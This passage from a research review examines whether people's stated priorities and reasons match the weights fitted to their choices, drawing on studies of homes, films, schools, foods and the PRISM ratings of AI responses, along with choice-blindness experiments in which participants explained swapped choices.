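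A doctor who guessed would include the right chart a quarter of the time. The doctors included it 48% of the time when it showed their fitted weights and 50% when it showed their stated weights. If some doctors knew their policy and the rest guessed, these rates would mean that about three in ten knew it. The doctors recognised their own earlier statements no better than the output of a regression they had never seen.

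People can recognise their own policy even when they can't state its weights accurately, because recognition tolerates errors about how large each weight is. The rater in the table above would state weights that are much too even. But if shown the second and third columns, the rater would probably pick the right one, since only the second puts accuracy first and clarity next. Stating the weights correctly requires knowing the size of each one and expressing it on the scale the researchers had in mind, whereas a rater can recognise the policy by knowing roughly how it differs from the others shown. The result therefore depends on which other policies are shown, and the task is much harder if they all put accuracy first.

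Harries and colleagues also pointed out that fitted weights draw on every judgment a person made, often hundreds, while the person states the weights only once, at the end. The stated weights are therefore more vulnerable to forgetting and careless answers.

Another of their explanations is that varying cues independently can make an accurate person look mistaken. In real patients, being overweight and having high blood pressure often go together, so a doctor might use whichever they notice first. In a set of invented patients where the two cues are unrelated, a doctor with this habit will switch between them from case to case. The regression then gives each cue a moderate weight, while the doctor, who has relied on both, rates both as very important. In line with this, Reilly and Doherty found higher correlations between stated and fitted weights when the cues kept their natural relationships.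 A rater who takes either citations or detailed explanations as a sign of correctness could show the same mismatch.

In a second study, Harries and colleagues recorded which information 30 family doctors chose to look at while making prescription decisions. What the doctors looked at resembled what they said had influenced them, but not the weights fitted to their decisions. Harries and colleagues suggest that doctors may know what they attend to rather than what changes their decisions. If raters are similar, someone who checks the citations in every response may sincerely report that citations were important even if checking them almost never changed their choice.

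### Which weights predict new choices?

Reilly and Doherty also found that the fitted weights predicted held-out judgments better than the stated weights did for almost every person. Newell and Shanks accept that the fitted weights seem to contain something people could not express, although the unevenness that Harries and colleagues described would also put the stated weights at a disadvantage.

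Stated policies predict judgments better when people can describe them in conversation. Newell and Shanks report a study by Ikomi and Guion (2000), who used structured interviews with flight instructors. For 12 of the 19 instructors, the policies they described predicted their judgments more accurately than fitted weights did. Two equally accurate methods would often produce a result like this by chance, so it does not show that interviews are superior. But stated policies did much better here than in the studies by Reilly and Doherty, where fitted weights nearly always predicted better than stated ones. An interview lets people describe exceptions and conditions, which dividing points does not, and in this respect it is closer to a free-text justification.

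Predicting a judgment from weights also requires a rule for combining them. Under a *compensatory* rule, such as a weighted sum, strength on one attribute can make up for weakness on another, as when a high salary makes up for a long commute. Under a *noncompensatory* rule it cannot, as when someone rejects every job with a commute of more than an hour, whatever the salary. In the example above, the stated weights favour response B if the rater adds up all the cues, but response A if the rater looks only at the most important one.

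Slaughter, Richard and Martin (2006), in *Comparing the Efficacy of Policy-Capturing Weights and Direct Estimates*, found that whether stated or fitted weights predict choices better can depend on the decision strategy researchers assume. They asked one group of participants directly for their weights on 14 job attributes and used policy capturing to estimate another group's weights. Three weeks later, the participants chose among hypothetical job offers. As the researchers had expected, the fitted weights predicted these choices better when they assumed a noncompensatory strategy, and the stated weights did better when they assumed a compensatory one.

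The delay makes the test more realistic than most, because a preference that matters to a developer should last at least a few weeks. But no participant supplied both kinds of weights, so the study compares two ways of predicting choices and does not measure anyone's self-insight. This also means that a claim such as "fitted weights predict better than stated ones" is incomplete without the rule used to turn the weights into predictions.

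### One hundred choices between homes or films

The largest modern test, reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), allowed the strategy to differ from person to person. Morris, Carlson and colleagues recruited 300 Americans for each of three studies and kept 235 to 251 in each after excluding people who, for example, had failed questions about the instructions. Participants made 100 choices between two options, each described by nine attributes in a table. In two studies the options were hypothetical homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third they were real films, described by qualities such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. Everyone had to wait seven seconds before each choice, which discouraged clicking without reading.

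Morris and colleagues considered three shortcuts that people might use in place of a full weighted sum:

- deciding on one attribute alone, such as size
- counting some attributes equally and ignoring the rest
- noting only which home is better on an attribute, not by how much, so that a lead of 400 square feet counts the same as a lead of 40.

Some of these can be combined, which gives six possible strategies including the plain weighted sum. Morris and colleagues fitted all six to each person's choices and averaged the resulting weights, giving more influence to the strategies that fitted better. They also tested the procedure on simulated people whose policies they knew, a kind of check that the older studies lacked. It identified the right shortcuts for more than 80 to 90% of the simulated people and recovered their weights almost perfectly. Only about 40% of the real participants used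 a full weighted sum, the strategy that earlier research had assumed for everyone.

After making their choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute on a 100-point scale, from not caring at all to the attribute having completely determined their choices. They also read a plain description of each shortcut and said how well it matched what they had done. Morris and colleagues then correlated each person's nine stated weights with their nine fitted weights.

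| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Mean correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Each person's top three attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Reported the whole strategy correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

These figures are much higher than the 0.34 for stockbrokers. An obvious objection is that people who decide on one attribute have an easy task. They get a correlation of 1 just by naming it, and they made up about half of the participants in the studies of homes. Leaving them out lowers the averages only slightly, as the third row shows. Another objection is that people may know which attributes they ignored without knowing how they weighed the others. The fourth row addresses this, and the correlations for homes remain high. (Correlations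 over three attributes are rough for any one person, but here they are averages over hundreds of people.)

The measure does not reflect whether people get the size of their weights right, so Morris and colleagues also calculated the average gap between stated and fitted weights. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gap was 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films.

People were less accurate about their strategy. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported whether they had used each of the three shortcuts, compared with 17% for random guessing. Most participants therefore got at least one wrong, even though many knew their weights well. Raters may likewise report what mattered to them more reliably than how they combined those factors.

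Morris and colleagues do not settle why the correlation was so much lower for films. Fewer people (about 15%) based their decisions on one attribute, but the average falls to 0.52 without them, so this is not the main reason. The qualities of real films may also be correlated, as when good plots come with good dialogue, which would make their weights harder to separate.

### Knowing one's own choices better than an onlooker

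An accurate report does not prove that people observed their own thinking. They might have noticed that they kept choosing the larger home and concluded that size mattered to them, or they might have relied on common knowledge about what people want in a home. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have no better information about the causes of their judgments than an onlooker has.

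Morris and colleagues tested this in two further studies, which yielded usable data from 421 observers. Each observer watched all 100 choices of one earlier participant and clicked on the same options, then answered the same questions about that person's weights and strategy. Unlike the original participants, the observers received a bonus for accuracy. Even so, their answers had an average correlation with the fitted weights of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which was 0.17 and 0.25 lower than for the participants' own answers. The participants' answers accounted for twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' did for homes, and five times as much for films.

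The observers' 0.63 for homes shows how much an outsider can infer from choices alone, and participants may have gained part of their accuracy the same way. Their advantage over the observers could also come from private memories rather than introspection, such as remembering having hated living in a small flat. Morris and colleagues found little support for this explanation, though they acknowledge that it remains possible. People with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate about themselves, and observers similar in age or background to the participant were no more accurate than other observers. The distinction matters less for using raters' reasons than for psychology, because a statement based on private memories would still give a developer information that the choices do not.

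Decision scientists did not expect this result. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 of them and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean forecast was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80. Senior faculty were the least accurate, with a mean of 0.32. The 147 scientists predicted almost exactly how many participants would report their whole strategy correctly (36%). Their low forecasts of the correlation were reasonable given the older research, but much of that research used small groups of students and fitted a weighted sum to all of them.

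### Choices between schools and between foods

Other recent work found less self-knowledge. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) asked people to choose among hypothetical high schools that differed on attributes such as graduation rate and average test score. In the first study, 191 participants made 14 choices, each among three schools with seven attributes, and then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. The stated weights and those fitted to their choices had an average correlation of 0.52. Across four studies, the averages ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Parents of high-school-aged children did no better than a general sample, and giving people an overall grade for each school did not help.

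Cash and Oppenheimer accounted for measurement error by simulating people who followed the participants' stated weights exactly. With the same 14 choices and the same analysis, the simulated people had an average correlation of 0.79, so even perfect self-insight would not have produced a correlation of 1. Dividing 0.52 by 0.79 gives about 0.66, a rough estimate of the correlation without this error. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the simulated people always chose the school with the highest total, while real people are less consistent, which makes their weights harder to recover.

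The correlations also measure something different from those of Morris and colleagues, who compared nine attributes within each person, whereas Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and compared people, asking whether those who said graduation rates counted more for them did give graduation rates more weight. Suppose one rater's fitted weights for accuracy, clarity and length are 70, 20 and 10, and another's are 60, 25 and 15. If both state 65, 20 and 15, each rater's stated weights correlate very highly with their fitted weights, but the statements cannot explain why the two ever disagree. Explaining disagreement requires raters to know how they differ from others, and the evidence that people know this is weaker. The comparison with observers in the study by Morris and colleagues provides some evidence. The observers knew as well as anyone what people usually want in a home,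 so the participants' advantage over them must have come from something more personal.

Stated and fitted weights predicted different choices of school in 16 to 21% of the decisions that Cash and Oppenheimer examined. Errors at that rate would do little harm to an average over thousands of choices. But if raters disagree about a quarter of the pairs in a dataset, errors in a fifth of all predictions could obscure most of the disagreement we want to explain.

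A study of food choices found almost no self-insight. For the undergraduate thesis *What You Bring to the Table*, Farber (2026) had 471 students and paid online participants make 27 choices between foods that differed on nine attributes, and then rank the attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that their choices indicated was most important, compared with the 11.1% expected from random guessing. Taken at face value, this contradicts Morris and colleagues, who also used nine attributes.

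The more likely explanation is that participants made too few choices. Twenty-seven choices amount to three per attribute, far below the usual ten, and simulations by Morris and colleagues indicated that they needed as many as 100 choices to measure individual weights accurately. If chance largely determines which attribute gets the largest estimated weight, even people with perfect self-insight will seldom match it. Farber also could not assign 53.8% of participants to any systematic strategy. They may have chosen erratically, or there may have been too little data to reveal a strategy. People may still know less about their choices of food than about their choices of homes, since taste and habit are hard to list in a table, but this study is not strong evidence for that.

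### From attribute tables to AI responses

Self-insight is probably harder when reading two AI responses than when reading a table of attributes. Morris and colleagues told participants whether a kitchen was good or bad, whereas a rater has to infer whether an answer is accurate, without a list of cues. Chen and colleagues distinguish reporting a perceived attribute from identifying the cues associated with that perception. The results for homes and films support the first kind of report, such as "I chose the one that seemed more accurate". They don't support the claim that a rater would know that length made the answer seem accurate, because no participant had to infer an attribute from anything else. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that attributes have a less noticeable influence when they aren't presented explicitly.

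The participants also answered guided questions about a fixed list of attributes. Morris and colleagues first asked them to describe in their own words how they had chosen, but did not analyse those answers in the paper. Their correlations are therefore better evidence about attribute ratings than about free-text justifications, in which raters must think of the relevant attributes without help.

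At the start of the studies, Morris and colleagues told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not say they would have to report it. Raters usually receive instructions about what to look for in the responses, and many work quickly. A developer could easily add a similar instruction. It is unknown whether this would help, because every participant in the studies received the instruction.

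Raters usually give their reasons after each choice, which may make their reports more accurate than those of these participants, who described their policy once, after 100 choices. Newell and Shanks describe an experiment by Lagnado and colleagues (2006) in which people learned to make predictions from several cues and rated their reliance on each cue after every prediction. The ratings correlated strongly with weights fitted to short runs of neighbouring predictions. Giving the ratings did not change people's accuracy, so it does not seem to have disrupted their judgments. When Speekenbrink and Shanks (2010) changed how useful the cues were partway through a task, people's reports followed the changes in how they used the cues.

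Delay and confusing labels can make people seem less aware of their weights than they are. Evans and colleagues (2003) taught people to predict job candidates' suitability from tests labelled A to F, and concluded that they had learned largely without awareness. But participants rated the tests only after 40 further predictions without feedback, and they did three tasks in one session with the same six letters. Newell and Shanks think participants may have mixed up the tasks. All three experiments used labelled cues, so none shows that asking people promptly helps them notice a cue they had overlooked.

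Accuracy also varied widely between people, from near perfect to worse than chance in the studies of homes and films. Some of this spread must be noise, because each person's correlation was calculated from only nine attributes. Differences in strategy, in how well the models fitted and in how well people understood the questions explained at most about a quarter of the spread. Morris and colleagues also measured reasoning ability, attention, experience and many other characteristics, but none of these reliably predicted who would be accurate. Questionnaires about how much insight people believed they had did not reliably predict it either, so a developer cannot find raters with good self-insight by asking them.

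Testing each rater directly would take a lot of time. The compulsory waits in the study by Morris and colleagues add up to almost 12 minutes for 100 choices between short tables. At two minutes per pair, 100 comparisons of full AI responses would take more than three hours. A developer with those comparisons could fit the rater's weights without asking for reasons. Reasons would be most valuable for raters who have judged only a few pairs, but there is little data to check those raters' reasons against.

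## Do the priorities people state predict how they rate AI responses?

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had most of them rate responses from 21 language models in late 2023. Before seeing any responses, participants said what mattered to them. Like most developers, researchers who use PRISM have many raters but only a few judgments from each.

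Participants first moved a slider between "Strongly disagree" and "Strongly agree" for statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". Seven of the statements were about qualities that participants would later judge in actual responses: factuality, writing quality, helpfulness, safety, creativity, coverage of several viewpoints, and fit with the participant's own values. None were about length, although some participants asked for "short" or "concise" responses in a free-text box. Nearly everyone rated factuality, good writing and helpfulness as very important, with averages between 87 and 90 out of 100. Opinions differed most about whether an AI model should reflect the user's values, where the average rating was 54.

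Participants then held about six conversations, some on any subject they liked and others on their values or a controversial topic. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant placed every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each position as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The conversation continued with the model that had scored highest. Afterwards, participants rated their favourite opening response on the seven qualities. They also rated how much each quality had mattered to their choice ("I chose this response because it was well-written") and wrote a comment on the whole conversation.

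The HelpSteer3 raters worked under detailed guidelines, but Kirk and colleagues gave no instructions about what makes a response good, so the scores reflect participants' own standards. The importance ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons participants gave later. Participants may have found it hard to say what they want in general. Someone who values safety may have discussed nothing dangerous or found none of the responses safe. To separate such explanations from poor self-insight, researchers need to compare the stated priorities with the scores themselves.

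### What the scores rewarded

Chen and colleagues did this for the 29,347 opening responses that 1,396 participants rated in 7,978 conversations. Their model compares only responses to the same message:

score = conversation + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + model + position + error

The conversation term accounts for how generous the participant was and how difficult the request was. The model and position terms keep length from looking more important than it is when a popular model tends to write long answers. Each x is how far a response differs from the others in its conversation on one of twelve text features, in standard deviations. Seven of the features were meant to approximate the qualities in the survey, and the other five had no counterpart there.

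| Feature of the response | Related quality in the survey | Change in score per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the request | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "As an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Freedom from defects such as cut-off sentences | Good writing | +1.58 |
| Warnings and caveats | Safety | +0.05 |

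Length had the strongest association with the scores, although the survey had no question about it. Even this association was modest, at 5.56 points, given that the best and worst responses in a conversation were typically 52 points apart. Model and position alone explained 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%. The analysis therefore leaves out most of what made participants prefer one response to another.

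Kirk and colleagues had tried to stop length from influencing the scores by telling the models to use about 50 words. The models did not always comply, and the median response that Chen and colleagues analysed had 57 words. At this length, a longer response often contains something useful that a shorter one leaves out, so a preference for 60 words over 30 doesn't imply a preference for 600 over 300. Length mattered again two years later in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that returning participants would choose a response.

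PRISM did not vary length experimentally, so participants may have been rewarding something that tends to come with it. Differences between the 21 models cannot fully explain the effect, because length still added 1.84 points per standard deviation later in each conversation, when participants compared two responses from the same model. But the longer response may have been better. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters judged some pairs again after the researchers had lengthened the weaker output. Even this comparison could not separate a bias towards length from a preference for real quality, since lengthening an answer can also improve it.

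The effect of length also depended on the conversation. It was 1.68 points stronger when people discussed something controversial than when they chose any subject, and it grew with the length of their own message. Two participants with the same tastes could therefore seem to weight length differently because they talked about different things.

### Three ways to measure the same quality

Nobody had asked participants how much length mattered to them, so its effect doesn't show that they misjudged themselves. A fairer test applies the moderation analysis described earlier to the seven qualities in the survey. A positive γ means people who say a quality matters more also reward it more. The test requires a way to measure how factual or safe each response is, and Chen and colleagues compared three ways.

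*Text proxies* are simple calculations on the wording. The proxy for safety counts phrases such as "be careful" and "seek professional help". The proxy for coverage of viewpoints counts phrases such as "on the other hand", and the one for creativity measures how varied the vocabulary is.

*Fitted combinations* use all twelve features, each weighted by how well it predicts what participants said they perceived. For example, if people tend to find longer responses more factual, length counts towards factuality.

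*Perceptions of the model* do not depend on the wording of a particular response. If other participants found a model's responses factual on average, all of its responses receive the same high value for factuality. Chen and colleagues constructed this measure and the fitted combinations from the answers of a random half of the participants and applied them to the other half, so that neither depended on the people being tested. They also removed the part of each person's perceptions that the person's own priorities predicted, in case, for example, people who care about safety tend to see it in every response.

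| Measure of the quality | Average γ over seven qualities | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxies | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Fitted combinations of features | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Other participants' perceptions of the model | 0.85 | 0.23 |

These figures come from a joint model of all three measures, so each figure shows what one measure contributes beyond the other two. A γ of 0.85 means that an AI model others perceive as one standard deviation safer gains 0.85 points more from a participant whose priority for safety is one standard deviation higher.

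The middle figure, 0.33, does not differ significantly from either of the other two after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence therefore supports a difference between text proxies and perceptions of the model, but not a steady improvement across the three measures.

Participants' stated priorities did not predict their scores when the researchers measured the qualities of responses with text proxies, but the same statements predicted the same scores when the researchers measured those qualities differently. A researcher who had used only the text proxies would have missed this relationship and might have wrongly blamed poor self-insight, which cannot explain the difference because the participants' self-knowledge was the same in both tests.

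Most of the proxies were poor measures. Only two of the seven were clearly associated with the quality they were supposed to capture, and both associations were weak (0.09 for freedom from defects and perceived good writing, 0.08 for viewpoint phrases and perceived coverage of viewpoints, on a standardised scale). Warnings had almost no association with perceived safety (−0.01), so someone who values safety but doesn't reward warnings may not think that warnings make a response safe.

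A single proxy may also not work for everyone. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses PRISM participants' survey descriptions of an ideal AI model. Truthfulness was the most common wish, at 49%, but participants meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, others wanted expert opinion, and some even wanted unpopular views, none of which a count of numbers and names would measure.

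Models that rated well on one quality tended to rate well on the others. The average correlation between the seven perceived qualities across the 21 models was 0.92, so participants who appeared to reward safety might only have been rewarding general quality. When Chen and colleagues removed the part that all seven perceptions shared, the average γ was 0.29, still clearly above zero. They also paired each priority with the wrong quality, for example by testing whether people who value safety reward creativity. The average was −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs in the same kind of model. The priorities therefore contain information about specific qualities.

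The perceptions may also have performed better because they were less noisy, which is harder to rule out. They average many people's judgments of a model, while the fitted combinations are imprecise, correlating at no more than 0.12 with the perceptions of participants who had not contributed to the fit. A more reliable measure gives a larger γ even if it is no closer to what participants had in mind. Participants also described only their favourite responses, so the averages reflect each model at its best. Independent judgments of how factual or safe each response was would help settle this, but PRISM has none. Chen and colleagues planned the test of the text proxies and a secondary check with perceptions before estimating any results, but they decided only later to compare all three measures and call that analysis exploratory.

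Stated priorities are still a weak guide to why two people disagree. With a γ of 0.85, participants whose priorities for a quality are two standard deviations apart would differ by only 1.7 points in how much a one-standard-deviation increase in it raises their ratings. The effect was largest for helpfulness (1.50) and good writing (1.43). For creativity (0.31) and for reflecting the participant's values (0.17), it could be due to chance. The result for values is unfortunate because participants' priorities differed most there, but it is not surprising, since other people's reports that a model reflects their values are little evidence that it reflects someone else's.

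### Comments and reasons

Participants' comments after each conversation were more informative about length. Chen and colleagues searched them for explicit requests such as "too long" or "more detail", and found that 7% of participants asked for shorter responses at least once and 24% asked for longer ones at least once. For each conversation, they calculated the share of the participant's other conversations with a request for shorter responses, minus the share with a request for longer ones.

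People who asked for shorter responses rewarded length less in their ratings. For someone who asked for shorter responses in one of five other conversations, the estimated effect of length was about 1.2 points lower than for someone who made no requests. The pattern also held when only earlier conversations counted, so participants were not merely describing scores they had already given.

However, participants' comments on a conversation had no detectable association with how they had rewarded length in that same conversation. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the one for other conversations. This is possibly because a comment combines a participant's lasting taste with a reaction to the conversation they have just had. A participant might choose the longest of four responses because it is the most informative, and then complain that it is too long.

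An independent reader checked a sample and found that about three in four of the requests the search detected were real, but that the search had missed roughly four in five of the requests participants made. Many were indirect, such as a wish for more examples. Errors like these usually weaken an association, though they can also exaggerate one.

Participants' relative priorities among the seven qualities did not detectably predict how much they rewarded length. Only the comments mentioned length, so this does not show that comments are a better way of asking than sliders. A slider for "short responses" might have worked just as well. Participants' absolute importance ratings did have some predictive value, mainly because people who wanted an AI model to reflect their values rewarded length less. Nobody had predicted this, and it has no obvious explanation.

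The reasons participants gave for their choices reflected what they had perceived. How important they said a quality was to their choice had a standardised association of 0.55 with how well they thought the response did on that quality, but only 0.03 with the matching text feature and 0.05 with length. Participants also distinguished between the qualities. When Chen and colleagues considered all seven perceptions together, a reason such as creativity depended mainly on perceived creativity and hardly at all on the other six perceptions.

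This close agreement is partly due to the design of the questionnaire. Participants chose a response first, then rated "This response was well-written" and "I chose this response because it was well-written" one after the other, so they could have invented both answers to justify the choice. Still, the two answers sometimes differed. Safety received the highest average for performance (85) but a much lower one as a reason (72), so many participants found a response safe without saying that this was why they chose it. For helpfulness, the two averages were nearly equal.

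If length makes responses seem factual, training on raters' choices can produce longer responses even when every rater sincerely reports preferring factual ones.

### Predicting scores in new conversations

Chen and colleagues tested whether this information is useful in practice by running the held-out comparison described earlier on the 1,309 participants with at least four conversations. The pooled baseline, which had no information about the individual, ordered 65.8% of response pairs correctly. They then added one kind of personal information at a time.

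| Addition to the pooled baseline | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on length and formatting from other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Liking for particular models in other conversations | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| The participant's written description of an ideal AI model | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Stated priorities, with perceptions of the model | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
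| Personal feature weights fitted to other conversations | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Reasons from other conversations | −0.17 | −0.40 to 0.07 |
| Stated priorities, with text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| A better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points means one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs. Only the gain from adding the comments had an interval entirely above zero, and with so many comparisons, even that result could be due to chance. Some additions made the predictions worse because the model estimated extra weights from noisy data, and the errors in those weights outweighed whatever it learned.

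The better pooled model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. It can learn, for example, that extra length helps only up to a point, or that length matters less when a response is off topic. About a third of the gain came from training on pairs of responses instead of single scores, and the rest came from this flexibility. Researchers who test personal information against a weak baseline can easily credit it with improvements that a better general model would have achieved without that information.

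Stated priorities had a clear γ of 0.85 but hardly improved the predictions, because an adjustment of about a point seldom changes the order of two responses whose scores are far apart. Priorities combined with perceptions of the model slightly reduced the error in the predicted scores, as did personal feature weights. Neither improved the predicted order, which a developer needs in order to know which response a user will prefer.

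PRISM participants rated each response only once, so we don't know how consistent they were or how much better any prediction could have been. If they were as inconsistent as the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, there was little room for improvement.

### Real differences that six conversations cannot reveal

The data suggest that participants differ in what they reward. Chen and colleagues separated the variation in each weight into a part that stays with a person and a part that changes from one conversation to the next. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spread their scores, the average weight of length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people generally prefer shorter responses, while one in six has a weight above 0.40. Four other features, including refusals and lists, also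 showed lasting differences between people after correction for multiple tests.

Such differences can be detectable in a group without being measurable in any one person. If someone tosses 1,400 coins six times each, and a lot more than the 22 expected from fair coins land on heads every time, some of the coins must be biased. But nobody could say which, because fair coins sometimes do this too. Similarly, a lasting taste for length pushes a person's scores in the same direction in every conversation. The effect is slight, so it can be detected across 1,396 people but not separated from the other influences on any one person's scores.

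The size of the problem follows from the definition of reliability:

reliability = variance of true weights / (variance of true weights + variance of errors)

In the simulations described earlier, the reliability of a length weight estimated from half of a person's conversations was 0.044. The variance of the errors is therefore about 22 times the variance of the true weights, so a typical error is nearly five times as large as a typical difference between people. The standard formula for how reliability grows with more data implies that a person would need about 60 conversations to reach a reliability of 0.5 and about 250 to reach 0.8, whereas PRISM participants had six.

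The evidence for lasting differences between raters depends on the statistical model. The test statistic for length was 103 in the real data but never rose above 8 in data simulated without such differences. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation if the model's assumptions are roughly right. But a method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to show whether raters really differ in how much weight they give length.

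### One hundred choices from each reader

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) collected far more judgments from far fewer people. Its 60 readers each chose between two short literary texts 100 times. The texts ranged from poems and old novels to stories from internet forums, and some were written by AI models. Before choosing, the readers answered a survey about how often and why they read, which genres they enjoy, and how important they find 12 qualities, such as rich characters or an original style. Three readers judged each pair, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance (average kappa 0.14).

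A small language model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted that reader's other choices with 75.8% accuracy, and 15 choices were enough for about 70%. These figures are somewhat too high, because Chung and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on the test pairs was best. They are also not directly comparable with the PRISM results, because each reader's model learned from the full texts instead of twelve features, and part of its accuracy must reflect tastes that most readers share.

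The survey answers were much less useful. Models that used them to predict individual readers' choices were right 50% to 63% of the time. The most accurate model started with weights shared by all readers and adjusted them slightly using the survey answers. Its accuracy may therefore come mostly from the shared weights, which Chung and colleagues did not test on their own.

Their experiments with general-purpose AI models come closer to isolating the effect of the survey answers. When a model was given five of a reader's choices, adding the survey answers and demographic details raised its accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points, to between 57% and 59%. When it was given a description of the reader's taste that another AI model had written from 90 choices, adding the same information did not raise accuracy. This fits the idea that statements are most useful when few choices are available, though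 the gains were small and may have come partly from the demographic details.

Chung and colleagues suggest that the survey may have left out what mattered, that 60 readers may be too few, or that readers' answers may contradict their choices. The number of readers alone could explain much of the result. Several of their models represented each reader's survey and demographic answers as 93 numbers, and had to learn how these numbers relate to taste from at most 54 readers. Even if everyone had described themselves perfectly, that would be too few readers to learn how a liking for "original style" affects the choice between two particular texts.

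In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), people wrote instructions for an AI model in their own words. As few as two of their choices predicted their preferences as well as these instructions did. Participants also often misjudged which of the two methods would represent them better.

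## Can people give convincing reasons for choices they did not make?

People can usually explain a choice easily, but their explanation may have little to do with what caused it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people usually can't observe the causes of their own judgments. When asked for a reason, they name a cause that seems plausible, based on general theories about why people like or dislike things. Their answer will be correct if the real cause is noticeable and seems plausible, and wrong otherwise.

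A rater who writes "it was more accurate" may therefore be relying on a theory about what makes a response good. The stated reason is correct if accuracy decided the choice, but the rater might well write the same sentence if length decided it.

### Reasons that an outsider could have guessed

In the best-known experiment, 52 passers-by in a store compared four pairs of nylon stockings, picked the best and explained their choice. The pairs were identical, yet people picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewers asked.

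A difference in quality could not have decided these choices, but it is less clear that people should have named position instead. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may have put off choosing the first stockings they saw, as shoppers often do. If so, they may have compared only quality, like the apartment hunter Newell and Shanks imagined. People may also have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish.

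The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the experiment's questions are about the causes of a decision process, whereas introspection is about the process itself. This may be a sound defense of introspection, but it doesn't help a developer, who wants to know what influenced the choice.

Another experiment supports the claim about plausible theories more directly. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Removing it changed the emotional impact that students reported by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. But 86% of those who had read the description said that it increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same, so an outsider could have guessed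 most of what the readers reported about themselves.

The experiment most relevant to attribute ratings used two interviews with the same teacher, who was friendly in one and cold in the other. Most students who saw the cold version found the teacher's accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said that these had made them like the teacher less. But their dislike had come first and had lowered their opinion of the accent. A rater who likes a response overall may similarly see it as more accurate, and then sincerely give accuracy as the reason. This could explain some of the close match between perceived qualities and stated reasons in PRISM.

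These experiments show that such errors happen, but not how often. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and did not claim that people can never be right. The main evidence that people can be right comes from Morris and colleagues, whose participants reported the weights behind their own choices more accurately than observers of those choices did.

### Explaining a swapped choice

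The stockings experiment can reveal a mistake only across the whole group, because any one person who chose the rightmost pair might have chosen it in any position. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals giving a false reason. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

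People noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 cases (13%). Including suspicions they voiced only afterwards, the figure is at most 26%. Of those who noticed none of the swaps, 84% believed they would have spotted one. Johansson and colleagues called this effect *choice blindness*. *Magic at the marketplace* (2010) also found it in supermarket shoppers who sampled pairs of jams and teas. They noticed no more than a third of the swaps, even though they sampled their supposed choice again before explaining it.

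Independent readers found the explanations for swapped faces as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Some of these explanations fit only the face the person had rejected, such as praise for dark hair from someone who had picked a blonde. Others fit only the face the person had originally chosen, such as praise for a smile when the photo they were holding showed a solemn face.

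Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with AI responses. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs from a preference dataset published by Anthropic. They saw both responses side by side and clicked on the better one. On half of the trials, a second page appeared after 0.8 seconds. It showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four of these ten pages, the response was the one the participant had just rejected. The page showed neither the other response nor the original A or B label, so participants could notice the swap only from memory.

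Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 objected to none. Wu sorted the justifications by which response each one fitted.

| Justification | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Fits the original response | 69 | 34.5% | Praises details about Columbus that only the original contained |
| Fits the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% | Praises a list of steps that only the swapped response contained |
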